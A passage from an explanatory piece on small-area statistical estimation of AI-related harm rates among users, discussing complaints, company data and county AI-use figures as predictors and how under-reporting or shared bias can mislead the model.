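Complaints are still a fairly good predictor if reporting varies as much as harm does, better than the average set of state predictors in Buttice and Highton's study of opinion. They add very little if reporting varies twice as much as harm. Nobody appears to have published a small-area model of AI harm with predictors of this kind, so it is unclear which row is closest to reality.

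Company data on conversations could be a better predictor, because people appear in it without filing a complaint. Useful figures would include the share of users in each region who ask for medical advice or show signs of distress, and the share who receive a bad response. The company would need to publish only regional totals, not messages.

County figures for AI use already exist, but they are good predictors of only some harm rates. Suppose 4% of users suffer a harm in every county. Given Microsoft's average rates of AI use, the harm rate among residents would be 1.3% in metropolitan counties and 0.6% in rural ones, and AI use would predict it perfectly. AI use would not help predict the rate among users, though, because that rate is the same everywhere. In small counties, Microsoft's estimates would also add little to a model that already includes age and urbanicity, because they are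 largely built from those variables.

### When they would mislead the model

Adding complaints as a predictor improves the estimates on average, but it can hide the groups that most need attention. The estimates suffer most where harmed people rarely report. The cell in the earlier example has 26 users and a true rate of 12%, three times the average. Without predictors, its pooled estimate averages 5.7%. With complaints that explain 44% of the differences between cells, the average estimate rises to 8.1% if people in this cell report as readily as everyone else. If they are only a sixth as likely to report, perhaps because they speak little English or distrust the company, the cell will have half the usual number of complaints per user, and the estimate will fall to 4.3%.

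A survey can check for this by asking people who report a harm whether they complained to anyone, as the US crime survey asks victims whether they told the police. But a survey of 2,500 users has only about 100 harmed respondents. If 10 of them complained, the estimated reporting rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The survey is therefore too small to show differences between 12 regions, let alone 96 cells.

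The relationship between the predictor and harm can also change over time. A lawsuit or a television report can prompt many complaints from one city, and an update to a company's detection system can suddenly change its figures even when nothing has changed for users. The analyst therefore has to re-estimate the relationship in each new survey instead of reusing last year's estimate.

An error is most misleading when the survey and the complaints share it. Suppose people in some regions are quicker to blame AI for problems it did not cause. They will file more complaints and also report more harm in the survey. Complaints will then look like an excellent predictor of harm, and the model will produce narrow intervals around estimates that reflect how readily people blame AI. Follow-up interviews that check the evidence for each report could expose the error, but surveying thousands more people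 in a few regions would not, because their answers would contain the same error.
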